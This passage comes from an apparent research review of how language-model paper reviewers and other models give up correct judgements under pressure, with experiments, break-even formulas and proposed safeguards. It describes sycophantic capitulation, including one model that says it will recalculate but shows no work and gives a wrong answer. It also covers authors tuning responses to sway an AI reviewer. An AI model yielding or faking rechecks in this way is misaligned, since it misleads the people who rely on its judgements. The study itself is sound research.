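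Human reviewers may also give scores that don't match what they write. Guo cites an analysis by Louis and colleagues in which the scores implied by the text of human reviews differed from the scores the reviewers gave, and the difference predicted later score changes. Some reviewers may therefore be changing their scores to match an opinion they held from the start. A matched control for human reviewers would detect these changes too.

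Instructions can also make an AI reviewer's scores rise after the author response. The AI reviewers in AgentReview, a simulation of peer review, have instructions not to give a 7 or higher before the author response unless the paper is exceptional. According to *Beyond Imitation* (2026), this is a likely reason why AgentReview's scores mostly lie between 4 and 6. The restriction no longer applies once the authors have responded, so scores can rise even if the response was worthless. Measurements of persuasion in such a system therefore partly reflect its instructions.

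### Newer models

Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 are now old models, and their successors review papers very differently. On 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, put 62% on the accept side, while Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put 10% there. No paper moved from reject to accept with the newer model. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% of 60 submissions, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%. Changing the model version affected the results far more than rerunning the same model did. Telling both Opus models that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions didn't close the gap between them.

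A stricter reviewer may give way just as easily. Guo gave the models no author responses, so the results don't show whether Opus 5.5 would keep its low scores under pressure. They do show that a figure such as 0.53 applies to specific model versions, and that a conference couldn't assume it still held after an update.

The new ICLR scale would also hide small concessions. Of the 475 reviews that the twenty models wrote for Guo's main sample, 473 gave a 2 or a 3, the two middle scores. A model that conceded a little on every paper would look firm unless its score rose from 2 to 3. Guo also asked the models to place each paper in a percentile of all submissions, and even models that gave nearly every paper a 2 used the percentiles to rank papers. An experiment on author responses should collect percentiles too.

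### A head-to-head experiment

The easiest improvement requires no human reviewers. Wang and colleagues have published their 100 manuscripts, so another team could repeat the experiment with current models and add a neutral follow-up. If scores also rose by half a point after the neutral follow-up, the response would have had no effect of its own. The comparison would show how much models yield to confident contradiction, but not whether they yield more than people do.

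For that, the mock conference proposed earlier for human reviewers could include models, with everyone reviewing the same new papers on the same scale and seeing no other reviews. Once experts had checked the objections, the experimenters would randomly send each reviewer either a neutral request to reconsider or an evidence-free response to the main objection, written by the same procedure for everyone. Let E be the share of reviewers who raise their score after the evidence-free response and C the share who do so after the neutral request. The quantity of interest is

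(E_model − C_model) − (E_human − C_human).

Subtracting C removes the effects of noise, drift and being asked twice. If the result is clearly above zero for sound objections, models give way more easily than people. If it is near zero, the rises that Wang and colleagues found reflect something people also do. The group that receives real evidence against unsound objections would stay in the study to detect reviewers who ignore authors.

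If about a quarter of scores rose in each group, roughly 150 reviews per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between models and people. Detecting a 10-point difference would take almost 600 per group. Running the models is cheap, so most of the money would go to the human reviews and the experts who check the objections. The experimenters should also test several model versions, since the human results would remain useful long after the first models were out of date.

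## What makes a language model abandon its own judgement

An AI reviewer that raises its score after an empty author response may be deferring to the author. It may also have been unsure of its criticism from the start, or have reread the paper and found a mistake in its review. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows what score the paper deserved. To tell them apart, researchers mostly use short questions with known answers. They let a model answer, contradict it, and count how often it abandons a right answer separately from how often it corrects a wrong one.

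### The same argument in two places

Kim and Khashabi had eight models answer multiple-choice questions on logic, medicine, everyday reasoning and academic subjects, and then picked questions on which another model disagreed. If the first answer was right, the other model's reasoning argued for a wrong one. If the first answer was wrong, the reasoning came from a model that had got the question right. They measured three persuasion rates:

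- F is the share of all cases in which the model ended up with the challenger's answer.
- F_c is the same share among cases where the first answer was correct, so it measures capitulation.
- F_i is the same share among cases where the first answer was incorrect, so it measures correction.

Each model received the counterargument both in a follow-up turn from a user and in a side-by-side comparison, where it chose between the two answers.

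| Model | Setting | F | F_c | F_i | F_i − F_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Follow-up | 36.2% | 23.5% | 49.0% | 25.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Side by side | 26.5% | 13.4% | 39.7% | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Follow-up | 86.0% | 80.3% | 91.6% | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Side by side | 56.5% | 43.4% | 69.7% | 26.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Follow-up | 65.1% | 49.6% | 80.6% | 31.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Side by side | 40.6% | 25.7% | 55.6% | 29.9 |
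| Llama 4 Scout | Follow-up | 77.9% | 66.7% | 89.1% | 22.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Side by side | 53.4% | 35.5% | 71.3% | 35.8 |

All eight models except GPT-4o mini accepted the challenge more often in a follow-up turn than side by side. But the last column makes the case for side-by-side judgement less clear. GPT-4.1 capitulated 10 points less often side by side, but it also corrected itself 9 points less often, so it changed its answer less often and was hardly better at changing it only when it was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick followed the same pattern. Capitulation fell much further than correction only for the other two Llama models.

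Pasting the authors' response into the conversation where the model wrote its review recreates the follow-up setting. It is unclear how much that matters for a current AI reviewer, because newer models have replaced all eight.

### Reasons and assertions

Kim and Khashabi also varied how much of the challenger's reasoning the model saw in the follow-up turn. On average, models accepted 24% of challenges that gave only an answer, 43% of those that included half the reasoning, and 56% of those that included all of it. Seeing more reasoning made models more likely to give up right answers as well as to correct wrong ones. Models responded somewhat to the quality of the reasoning, since another model tended to grade the reasoning in accepted challenges higher than in rejected ones.

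A casual assertion was more persuasive than any of these challenges. When the user wrote that the answer should be C, models switched 84% of the time and gave up 76% of their correct answers. The answer-only challenge contained the same information but persuaded them less than a third as often. Its wording was more formal, but it also told the model to consider its earlier analysis, and that instruction may explain part of the difference.

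Even when a bare assertion gave it no argument to evaluate, GPT-4.1 gave up its wrong answers more often (82%) than its right ones (47%). It may have been less sure when it was wrong, recognised the right answer on seeing it, or worked the question out again. Llama 3.3 70B gave up about 98% of its right and wrong answers alike.

Longer arguments persuade some models more often, but not all. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments of one to ten sentences for wrong answers to 2,052 exam questions. They then showed these arguments to models that had answered correctly, describing each only as reasoning that supported another choice. Two smaller Qwen models changed their answers about 10 percentage points more often after ten-sentence arguments than after one-sentence arguments. GPT-5.1, one of the models that raised their paper review scores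 after responses without evidence, changed its answers 25% of the time after one-sentence arguments and 21% after ten-sentence arguments, a difference within the margin of error. Length may therefore matter less than whether a challenge gives any reasons.

Some arguments mislead models much more often than others. For each question, Nikeghbal and colleagues selected the argument that had misled the most models. These arguments raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-9B abandoned correct answers from 46% to 69%, but GPT-5.1's rate hardly changed. GPT-5.1 had also written the largest share of the selected arguments, so a model that resists bad arguments may still be good at writing them. Authors who test many drafts on an AI reviewer would be making a similar selection.

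### Opinions and bare challenges

Neither of these experiments had a matched control. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, built theirs around one. They took a question and a model's answer to it, added one line from a user, and asked the model to answer again. The control was the same transcript with the user's line deleted. They ran 762,018 such replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If r is the share of replays in which the model leaves its first answer, the effect of a line over N questions is

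Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ,line − rᵢ,control).

In the main questions, the model read 240 short first-person stories and decided whether each narrator had acted wrongly or acceptably. The stories have no agreed correct verdict, so the results measure shifts in the model's judgement, not errors. In some lines, the user stated the opposite verdict, for example by saying they were fairly confident the action was wrong. In others, the user disputed the answer without offering a verdict ("I don't think your answer is right").

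| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

Huang and Zhang compared how ten of the models ranked under each line, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The rankings were similar across opinions of different strengths (0.82) and across disputes (0.88), but the average correlation between an opinion and a dispute was −0.01. The same separation appeared on new stories with reworded lines.

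Stronger wording from the user didn't reliably change models' verdicts more. Haiku 4.5's verdict shifted by 36 points when the user gave a hesitant opinion but by only 11 when the user sounded certain, while Sonnet 5's shifted more with each increase in the user's confidence. Insults had almost no effect on most models.

Authors usually apply both kinds of pressure in their responses. They dispute objections ("The reviewer has misunderstood our method") and assert the opposite verdict ("our results are a significant advance"). A conference that tested candidate models only by asking "Are you sure?" could easily choose one that keeps its judgement when authors dispute an objection but abandons it when they assert the opposite verdict.

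### How sure the model was

Before applying any pressure, Huang and Zhang had each model judge every story 21 times. If p is the share of these answers that fall on one side, then

u = 1 − |2p − 1|

is 0 when the model always gives the same verdict and 1 when it splits evenly. A split of 17 to 4 gives about 0.38, just inside the range they treated as unsure. Across ten models, an opposing opinion moved answers about 40 points more in that range than on stories where all 21 verdicts agreed. For a bare dispute the difference was 37 points.

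The opposing opinion moved Sonnet 5 by 92 points on the ten stories where it was unsure and by 17 points on those where it had been unanimous, a difference that its average hides. The unanimous stories still accounted for more than half of its total movement because there were so many of them. So an AI reviewer can look fairly firm over a whole conference and still give way on nearly every close call, where a changed score matters most. It can also give up objections that it would otherwise have raised every time.

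In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on medical and business questions. They sampled each model's answer 50 or 100 times, then had a user suggest a randomly chosen wrong option. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched in 5.5% of cases when its samples had all agreed and 22% when they had not. On medical diagnosis, the figures were 17% and 18%, so uncertainty made little difference. They call a switch sycophancy only when the model had been certain, and attribute the rest to uncertainty.

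The distinction is useful for diagnosis, but an author benefits from a wrongly withdrawn objection either way. Guo and colleagues also found that models switched more when the user seemed to be an expert and when the suggestion was plausible. An AI reviewer will regularly face both conditions, because authors usually know more about their paper than anyone else and most wrong responses are plausible.

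Asking the model how confident it is probably won't identify the objections at risk. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the confidence a model states reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. The probabilities it assigns to its possible answers are a better guide to whether it is right. A written objection has no short list of possible answers, so a system could instead review the paper several times and count how often the objection recurs. That would measure only the model's consistency, since a model can repeat the same misreading every time.

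### Rechecking and giving in

Huang and Zhang used an arithmetic task to test whether pressure moves models towards correct answers. A small program updates two counters over many rounds, and the model must say whether the first counter ends above or below a given number. Models often make mistakes tracking the counters. Huang and Zhang ran this task on six of the eleven models.

A model whose first answer was unusual for it may return to its usual answer after any nudge, which would look like correction if the usual answer is right. To allow for this, they measured how much more a line dislodged wrong answers than correct ones, first on problems the model usually got right (T₊) and then on problems it usually got wrong (T₋). The truth effect is the average,

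τ = (T₊ + T₋) / 2.

When Sonnet 4.6 faced a fairly confident opposing opinion, T₊ was 61 points and T₋ was 41, which gives a τ of 51. The pressure moved the model towards the truth even on problems it usually got wrong. When the user merely disputed its answer, τ was 65.

Sonnet 4.6 seems to have managed this by redoing the calculation. Without pressure, it wrote out intermediate values in 15% of its replies. After four of the six polite challenges, that share rose to between 70% and 91%, and roughly nine in ten of those replies ended on the correct side. When the user claimed to be certain, only 43% of replies contained such work, and the model often switched its answer without showing any, though it still moved mostly towards the truth. This is a reason to worry about confident authors in particular, because their confidence may make an AI reviewer check less even when it doesn't make it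 concede more often.

Haiku 4.5 changed its answers even more and got worse. After the fairly confident opinion, its τ was −16.5, meaning it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. It switched in 98% of the replies that showed no work. In one transcript, it correctly answered that the counter would be below 93.5 after 54 rounds. When the user disagreed, it wrote that it would recalculate carefully from the start, but it showed no calculation and reported 94, when the true value was 87. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", however, Haiku 4.5 gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones.

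Counting only changed answers would make these two models look partly alike, though one was correcting itself and the other was giving in. An AI reviewer that withdraws an objection because "the appendix confirms the authors' point" may have read the appendix or may be doing what Haiku 4.5 did. A model can also do real work without carrying it through to its answer. When models restarted the arithmetic, the rounds they wrote out were correct in over 98% of replies, and the wrong values came from the result they stated after they stopped writing out rounds.

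Huang and Zhang ran nine of their eleven models, including all six in the arithmetic test, with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. The models could still write out their work in the reply, but they had little or no chance to think first. An AI reviewer would normally be able to think first, and might also have search and code tools. More models might then recheck as Sonnet 4.6 did. But a model could also use the extra thinking to come up with a better excuse for agreeing, and the replays don't test which happens.

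### The model's own earlier words

A reviewer can see its own review when it reads an author response. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how seeing its own earlier answer affects a model. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. Gemma could see its own first answer half the time, and otherwise a placeholder covered it.

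After opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39% of the time when it was visible. Gemma kept the visible answer more often because it was presented as its own. When the researchers attributed that answer to a different model, Gemma changed it about as often as when the first answer was hidden. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports this with six newer open-weight models, which assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

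Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. If a model has confidence p in its answer, and an adviser who is right with probability a picks the other option, its confidence should fall to

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

If the model is 80% confident in its answer (p = 0.8) and receives opposing advice that is 70% accurate (a = 0.7), the formula gives a new confidence of 0.63, so the model should be less sure but keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence on average 2.6 times as far as the formula does, which would lower it from 0.8 to about 0.37 and reverse the answer. Supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far as the formula does.

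When a question has two possible answers, an adviser who is right half the time provides no information. Gemma still switched more often than not after such advice when it could not see its first answer, unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. Of these experiments, this is probably the closest to an author response that offers no evidence. Kumaran and colleagues report both biases across several models, and on reasoning tasks as well as factual ones, in the version *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026, though the models are now old.

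The two biases pull in opposite directions. Together they could explain why, when AI reviewers read confident responses without evidence, their scores stayed close to the initial ones but almost always rose slightly. Nobody has tested this explanation on reviews.

Telling a model that it wrote the opposing argument can also make it abandon a correct answer. When Nikeghbal and colleagues presented the argument for the wrong option as the model's own work from an earlier session, every model gave up correct answers more often. The average increase was 7 percentage points, and GPT-5.1's rate rose from 23% to 30%. An author who quotes a favourable sentence from an AI review back to the reviewer may similarly make it more likely to drop a correct criticism, whether or not the author quotes it honestly.

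A reviewer that has written out its reasoning should be less likely to abandon its judgement, and Huang and Zhang found some support for this. They replaced Sonnet 4.6's arithmetic answers with their own texts. Pressure raised the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers by 17 to 32 percentage points when the text gave only a value and verdict, and by 4 to 6 points when it included the full derivation. But a derivation with a planted error also made the model less likely to correct a wrong answer than a wrong value alone did, by 29 points after a polite dispute and by 41 after "Are you sure?" Sonnet 4.6 still corrected flawed derivations far more often than it abandoned correct ones.

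The protection of wrong answers appeared again when Sonnet 4.6 was tested on new programs, but the protection of correct answers was too uncertain to confirm. Haiku 4.5's behavior varied with the kind of pressure. On the moral stories, a written rationale helped only slightly, and much of that benefit remained when the rationale was replaced with filler of the same length that contained only assertions that the model had thought carefully. An AI reviewer may therefore be harder to talk out of its objections partly because its review is long, whether or not the objections are sound.

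### Firm models and fixed settings

*Who Flips?* provides the best evidence that how readily a model changes its answer depends mainly on the model itself. When challenged, Qwen3.5-35B gave up 17.5% of its correct answers and Llama 3.1 8B gave up 97.3%. Nikeghbal and colleagues also had the models argue against one another, and found that which model was challenged explained 77% of the variation in how often answers changed, while which model was arguing explained 12%. But they kept the wording of the challenge and the answer format almost constant, so their results can't show how changing either would affect a model's behaviour.

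In Huang and Zhang's tests, how far a model's answers moved after an opposing opinion on one task often did not predict how far they moved on another. GPT-5 mini moved more than any other model on the moral stories but barely moved on arithmetic. Haiku 4.5 was in the middle on the stories but moved by about 70 points on arithmetic. "Sycophantic" therefore describes a model with a particular task, prompt and answer format, and a conference would have to test the whole combination it planned to use.

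The phrasing of a yes/no question also matters. Models under pressure tended to shift towards "no", by as much as 26 points for Sonnet 4.6, whether they were asked if an action was wrong or if it was acceptable. After reading an author's response, an AI reviewer with this tendency would be more likely to drop its objection if asked "Does your objection still stand?" and more likely to keep it if asked "Has the response resolved your objection?" A developer who tested only one phrasing could mistake this effect for weakness or firmness in the reviewer.

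Two models hardly changed their verdicts on the moral stories in any of these tests. Claude Opus 5 kept its verdicts whether or not it had been unsure beforehand, and did so without extended reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed its usual verdict in 2 of 24,000 replays. So the newest models don't necessarily give way as the models in the older experiments did.

Huang and Zhang's results don't establish whether either model would accept a correction. Opus 5 got nearly all the arithmetic right in a pilot, which left too few mistakes to study, and they did not run GPT-6 Astra on it. When they gave Opus 5 a transcript in which it appeared to have given a verdict it seldom reached itself, an opposing opinion from the user did not bring it back to its usual verdict, although the same treatment moved the other nine models by at least 32 points. That could mean that Opus 5 stands by whatever it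 appears to have said, in which case as a reviewer it would keep unsound objections as well as sound ones.

### From single answers to full reviews

In all these experiments, the model gives one short verdict, whereas an AI reviewer would have to weigh many objections at once, sometimes over several rounds. No published experiment has measured capitulation and correction separately over a long, open-ended review whose objections experts had checked.

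Results from the short experiments conflict on whether a model would defend a full review more or less firmly. A long review gives the model much more of its own text to stay consistent with, which should make it firmer. But many objections concern matters of judgement, where models may be less firm. In *Who Flips?*, models gave up correct answers 81% of the time on questions about moral disputes and 75% on professional law, compared with 21% on elementary mathematics. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that plausible counterarguments are easier to construct when an answer depends on interpretation.

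Researchers could measure F_c and F_i for real papers by using planted errors, like those AAAI's organisers put in copies of published papers. An objection to a planted error is sound for the altered copy and unsound for the original, so researchers could give a model the same objection and author response with each version, then compare each result with a replay that leaves out the response. This would work for a wrong equation or a mislabelled table, but not for a lack of novelty, because nobody can plant that in a paper and be certain it is there.

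## Whether an AI reviewer can be firm and still accept correction

A reviewer that reads an author's response may drop a sound objection or keep an unsound one, while a reviewer that ignores responses keeps all its objections, good and bad. Which policy leads to fewer mistakes depends on how good the original objections were.

### The break-even point

Let q be the share of a reviewer's objections that are sound, c the rate at which it drops sound objections after a response, and i the rate at which it drops unsound ones. A verdict is right if the reviewer keeps a sound objection or drops an unsound one. If the reviewer ignores every response, the share of right verdicts is simply q. If it reads them, the share is

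q(1 − c) + (1 − q)i.

Reading responses therefore adds right verdicts only when (1 − q)i is larger than qc, which means

q < i / (i + c).

The ratio i/c has to exceed the odds that an objection is sound, q/(1 − q). If four in five objections are sound, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to drop an unsound objection as a sound one, and more than nine times as likely if nine in ten are sound.

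The persuasion rates that Kim and Khashabi measured on exam questions can stand in for c and i. The table uses the average rates over eight models.

| How the model meets the challenge | c | i | Break-even q | Right verdicts per 100 objections if 80 are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never sees the challenge | 0% | 0% | – | 80 |
| Follow-up turn with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 0.60 | 57 |
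| Side by side | 31% | 56% | 0.64 | 66 |
| Follow-up turn with a bare assertion | 75.7% | 92.9% | 0.55 | 38 |

In the follow-up turn with full reasoning, the reviewer drops 36 sound objections along with 13 unsound ones. Side-by-side judgement does less damage, but the reviewer still does worse than if it had never seen the response.

Kim and Khashabi's own summary, which looks more favourable, subtracts c from i to get a net gain of 21 points for the follow-up turn and 25 points for the side-by-side comparison. But they chose their questions so that the model's first answer was right about half the time, and at q = 0.5 reading challenges improves the verdicts whenever i is larger than c. With the same rates at q = 0.8, reading challenges makes the verdicts worse.

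No published study seems to have measured q for AI reviews. The relevant q is the share of sound objections among those the authors dispute, which may differ from the share in the whole review. Authors who know their paper well will mostly dispute objections they believe are wrong, which lowers q. If authors have a language model write a defence against every point, q is the same as the share in the whole review. Making responses easier to write therefore makes it riskier for an AI reviewer to give weight to them, even if no single response becomes more persuasive.

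One mistake may also do more harm than the other. If dropping a sound objection does w times as much harm as keeping an unsound one, the break-even point becomes i/(i + wc). For side-by-side judgement, this changes the break-even point from 0.64 to 0.47 when w is 2 and to 0.78 when w is one half. Setting w to 2 might suit a conference that worries most about publishing errors.

These thresholds are illustrations rather than estimates for a current AI reviewer, because they come from multiple-choice questions and models that were current in 2025. In Kim and Khashabi's set-up, a mistaken model always received an argument for the right answer. Real authors sometimes defend a good paper badly, which would lower i. When the model was right, the opposing argument came from another model that had simply got the answer wrong, whereas an author can pick the most persuasive of twenty drafts, which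 would raise c. Both differences would push the break-even point below 0.60. Newer models may be firmer, but that helps only if they still drop unsound objections.

### Training against sycophancy

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested what else changes when a model is trained to yield less under pressure. They asked four small open-weight models questions about common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and algebra. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note supporting the right one.

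Before any training, the models on average gave up 17% to 74% of their right answers under pressure. When given the note, they corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers. When the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, they corrected 40% to 56%. Authors always write in their own voice, so an AI reviewer may give their evidence less weight than it deserves.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to make a model more likely to give the preferred one. They trained one version to keep right answers under pressure, another to accept evidence, and a joint version to do both.

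On the fact-checking questions, pressure training made Llama 3.1 8B yield 33 percentage points less often, but also accept evidence 54 points less often. Before training, it yielded in 91% of cases and accepted evidence in 80%. If those rates also held on the test questions, training lowered the yielding rate, c, to about 58% and the acceptance rate, i, to about 26%. The model kept more right answers but became less selective, and its break-even point fell from 0.47 to 0.31.

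Joint training worked better on the obscure facts, where it cut the same model's yielding by 47 points and raised its acceptance of evidence by 14. It improved both behaviours in nine of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset. So developers can sometimes improve both, but they have to check each time. Pressure training made Qwen3-8B, by far the firmest model at the start, yield more on all four datasets.

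Yielding and accepting evidence may be hard to separate because they use many of the same parts of a model. On the misconception questions, Ma and colleagues listed the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour, and 32 to 45 of them were the same, depending on the model. They also adjusted the models' internal activity directly. Removing the overlap between the two directions of adjustment raised the number of settings that increased acceptance of evidence without increasing yielding, but only from 5 to 10 out of 36. Even the best gains were mostly a few points.

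In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They switched off a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. The models then deferred less to users and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

### Telling a model to stand firm

A conference that uses a commercial model can't usually retrain it, but it can change the instructions. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested six such changes on 23 open-weight models. Each model answered a question alone and was then told that several other models all agreed on a different answer. Resistance is the share of right answers the model kept when the others were wrong. Receptivity is the share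 of wrong answers it replaced when the others were right. In the notation above, c is 1 minus resistance, and i is receptivity.

The table covers MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The last column applies the break-even formula to the averages.

| Instruction | Resistance | Receptivity | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.6% | 0.70 |
| Question Distillation | 80.0% | 53.8% | 0.73 |
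| Anchored Reconsideration | 79.8% | 48.9% | 0.71 |
| Reflection | 82.8% | 44.3% | 0.72 |
| Reason step by step | 77.5% | 61.8% | 0.73 |

Except for step-by-step reasoning, the instructions raised resistance but lowered receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo found that the averages for these methods fell close to a straight line, which they call a frontier, on each of three datasets. They had written Anchored Reconsideration specifically to avoid this tradeoff. It instructs the model to decide on the merits, to favour neither its own answer nor the majority's, and to switch only for a reason it can name. It raised resistance by 5 points and lowered receptivity by 11.

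A firmer instruction can reduce mistakes even when most objections are sound. If 80 of 100 objections are sound, these rates give 72 right verdicts without an instruction and 75 with Reflection. But a model that never saw the challenges would get 80 right. Reflection helps here by making the model less responsive to challenges, and a conference can do that more simply by not showing the model the author response, as AAAI did.

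Hussain and Nielbo attribute the frontier to the information in the exchange. A confident peer looks the same whether right or wrong, so an instruction can make a model trust its peers more or less but can't tell it which ones to trust. The model needs other information for that, and working out the answer can provide it. On twenty MMLU subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, step-by-step reasoning raised resistance from 71% to 78% and receptivity from 63% to 73%. The break-even point rose from 0.68 to 0.77. Reasoning made no clear difference on subjects that depend on recall. It also didn't improve on the frontier for very hard science questions, where the models seldom completed a correct derivation.

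An AI reviewer will meet both kinds of dispute. It can rework a contested equation, but it can't determine by reasoning alone whether somebody published the same idea in 2019. On short factual questions without answer options, the models kept only 18% of their right answers when their peers disagreed. An author who claims that an idea is new may therefore persuade a model that has no search tool. Hussain and Nielbo expect search and other tools to help more than reasoning does, but they haven't tested this.

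Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found less benefit from reasoning. They tested four smaller models and showed each one answers from six simulated peers. When they asked the models to reflect on the conversation and revise if necessary, the share of right answers that the models abandoned after seeing wrong peers' answers fell from 64% to 41%. The share of wrong answers that they corrected after seeing right ones also fell, from 53% to 33%. The break-even point stayed at 0.45. Step-by-step reasoning cut the loss of right answers to 37%, but it also made the models less likely to accept corrections.

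The timing of the reasoning may explain the difference from Hussain and Nielbo's result. Qu and colleagues had the models reason before their first answer as well, and that reasoning stayed in the conversation. Models whose early reasoning was wrong tended to stick with it. An AI reviewer might therefore do better to work through a disputed point again without seeing its original argument, though neither paper compares the two approaches.

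Qu and colleagues' title has weaker support. Models abandoned right answers 47 points more often when their peers agreed on a wrong answer, but corrected wrong answers only 19 points more often when their peers agreed on the right one. Both increases are measured against a mixed group in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. That baseline already favours the right answer, so it makes misleading a model look more powerful than correcting it. In Kim and Khashabi's experiments, every model dropped wrong answers more readily than right ones.

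Current frontier models show the same trade-off. Shapira and colleagues added a claim to exam questions and attributed it either to the user or to a trustworthy source, such as an expert or a textbook. The claim was correct in half the cases. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the users' claims and 98% of the trustworthy sources' claims. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Huang and Zhang had left open whether Opus 5, which hardly changed its judgments in their tests, would accept a correction. Shapira and colleagues' figures pool correct and incorrect claims, so they don't give c and i separately. But a model that adopts only 27% of claims when half are correct must be rejecting many correct ones. Instructions that warned the models about deferring to users also made them adopt fewer claims from trustworthy sources.

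Hiding the author probably won't solve the problem either. When Shapira and colleagues told models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer, the models still followed the user's false belief about as often as before. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), the bare statement "The answer is X", attributed to nobody, led models to abandon 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when the researchers just asked the question again. The same kind of statement corrected 63.1% of wrong answers. Removing an author's name, flattery or confident tone from a response would still leave the claim, which seems to be the main reason models change their answers.

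### Ruling on each objection

If instructions mostly change how much a model listens, a conference has more to gain from changing what the model sees and what it has to decide. An invented case shows how. An AI reviewer gives a score of 5 to a paper on forecasting electricity demand and raises three objections:

- The authors never test their method on public holidays. This is unsound, because Appendix D contains the test.
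- The authors scaled their data with averages that include the test period, so the method had indirect access to the answers. This is sound.
- An improvement of 2% is too small to matter. This is a matter of judgement.

The authors reply that Appendix D covers holidays, that their scaling is standard practice and can't have affected the results, and that 2% would save a grid operator a lot of money. If the conference pastes this reply into the reviewer's conversation and asks for a new score, the score might go from 5.0 to 5.6. The area chair couldn't tell from the new score whether the reviewer had found Appendix D or had given up the objection about scaling.

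A system could instead rule on each objection separately. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces EquiReview-R, which revises AI reviews this way. For each objection, it records the alleged fault, the strongest evidence for and against, and what would settle the matter. It then keeps the objection, narrows it, merges it with another, drops it as refuted or already answered, or marks it as unresolved. After ruling on the existing objections, it looks for faults the review missed.

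Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 271 new papers. In 15.5% of the original AI reviews, at least one serious objection should have been removed or narrowed. After revision this fell to 8.1%, while coverage of known issues hardly changed (95.4% before and 95.1% after). A control system that used about as much computing to generate further criticism ended at 17.3%, so extra computing alone doesn't explain the improvement. EquiReview-R made about 24 model calls per paper, compared with 8 for the original review, and generated nearly three times as much text.

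These numbers look like a high i with a c near zero, as the break-even condition requires. But language models judged which objections were justified, and no author argued back. The experiment shows that a system can weed out unsound objections by rereading the paper, but not that it would keep its sound ones when faced with a persuasive response.

In the invented case, the holiday objection is settled if the paper reports results for holidays, and the scaling objection is settled if the averages come from the training period only. The system should write these conditions down before it reads the response. Otherwise, if the authors reply that their scaling is standard practice, the system could end up considering what other people do instead of checking the authors' data.

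Deciding whether a response meets such a condition can be hard even for a strong model. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI research agent build a test, Rebuttal Bench, from real reviews, author responses and reviewers' replies at ICLR, *Nature Communications* and *eLife*. A model taking the test must judge whether each of the authors' claims resolves the weakness the reviewer raised. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 out of 100 on a version built from brief human directions and 65.9 on one built from detailed directions.

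The 65.9 probably understates how well Opus 5 would do on ordinary responses. Each version has only ten tasks. The agent worked through ten drafts, and Li and colleagues selected the one their own model found hardest among those that passed quality checks. Even so, separate rulings still leave a difficult judgement to make, though they show where it is so that somebody can check it.

### A fresh judge or a separate decider

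A fresh judge could make the rulings instead of the model that wrote the review. It would be given the scaling objection and the authors' reply together, with no earlier conversation, and decide which is right. Using a fresh judge adds at least one model call per objection. Going by Kim and Khashabi's averages, it would raise the break-even point only from 0.60 to 0.64.

Labels that show who wrote each text could undo even this gain. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed Gemma's first answer to a different model, Gemma abandoned it far more often. A judge that reads "the reviewer's objection" and "the authors' correction" may likewise treat the objection as somebody else's and abandon it too easily. Neutral labels and a random order should help, but nobody has tested them on reviews.

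A second judge also has to be right to be useful. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, models abandoned fewer right answers when one peer gave the right answer against a wrong majority. Devil's Advocate, a published method that adds a peer with a different wrong answer, had almost no effect on the models' resistance to the majority. So a conference gains little from a panel of judges that tend to make the same mistakes.

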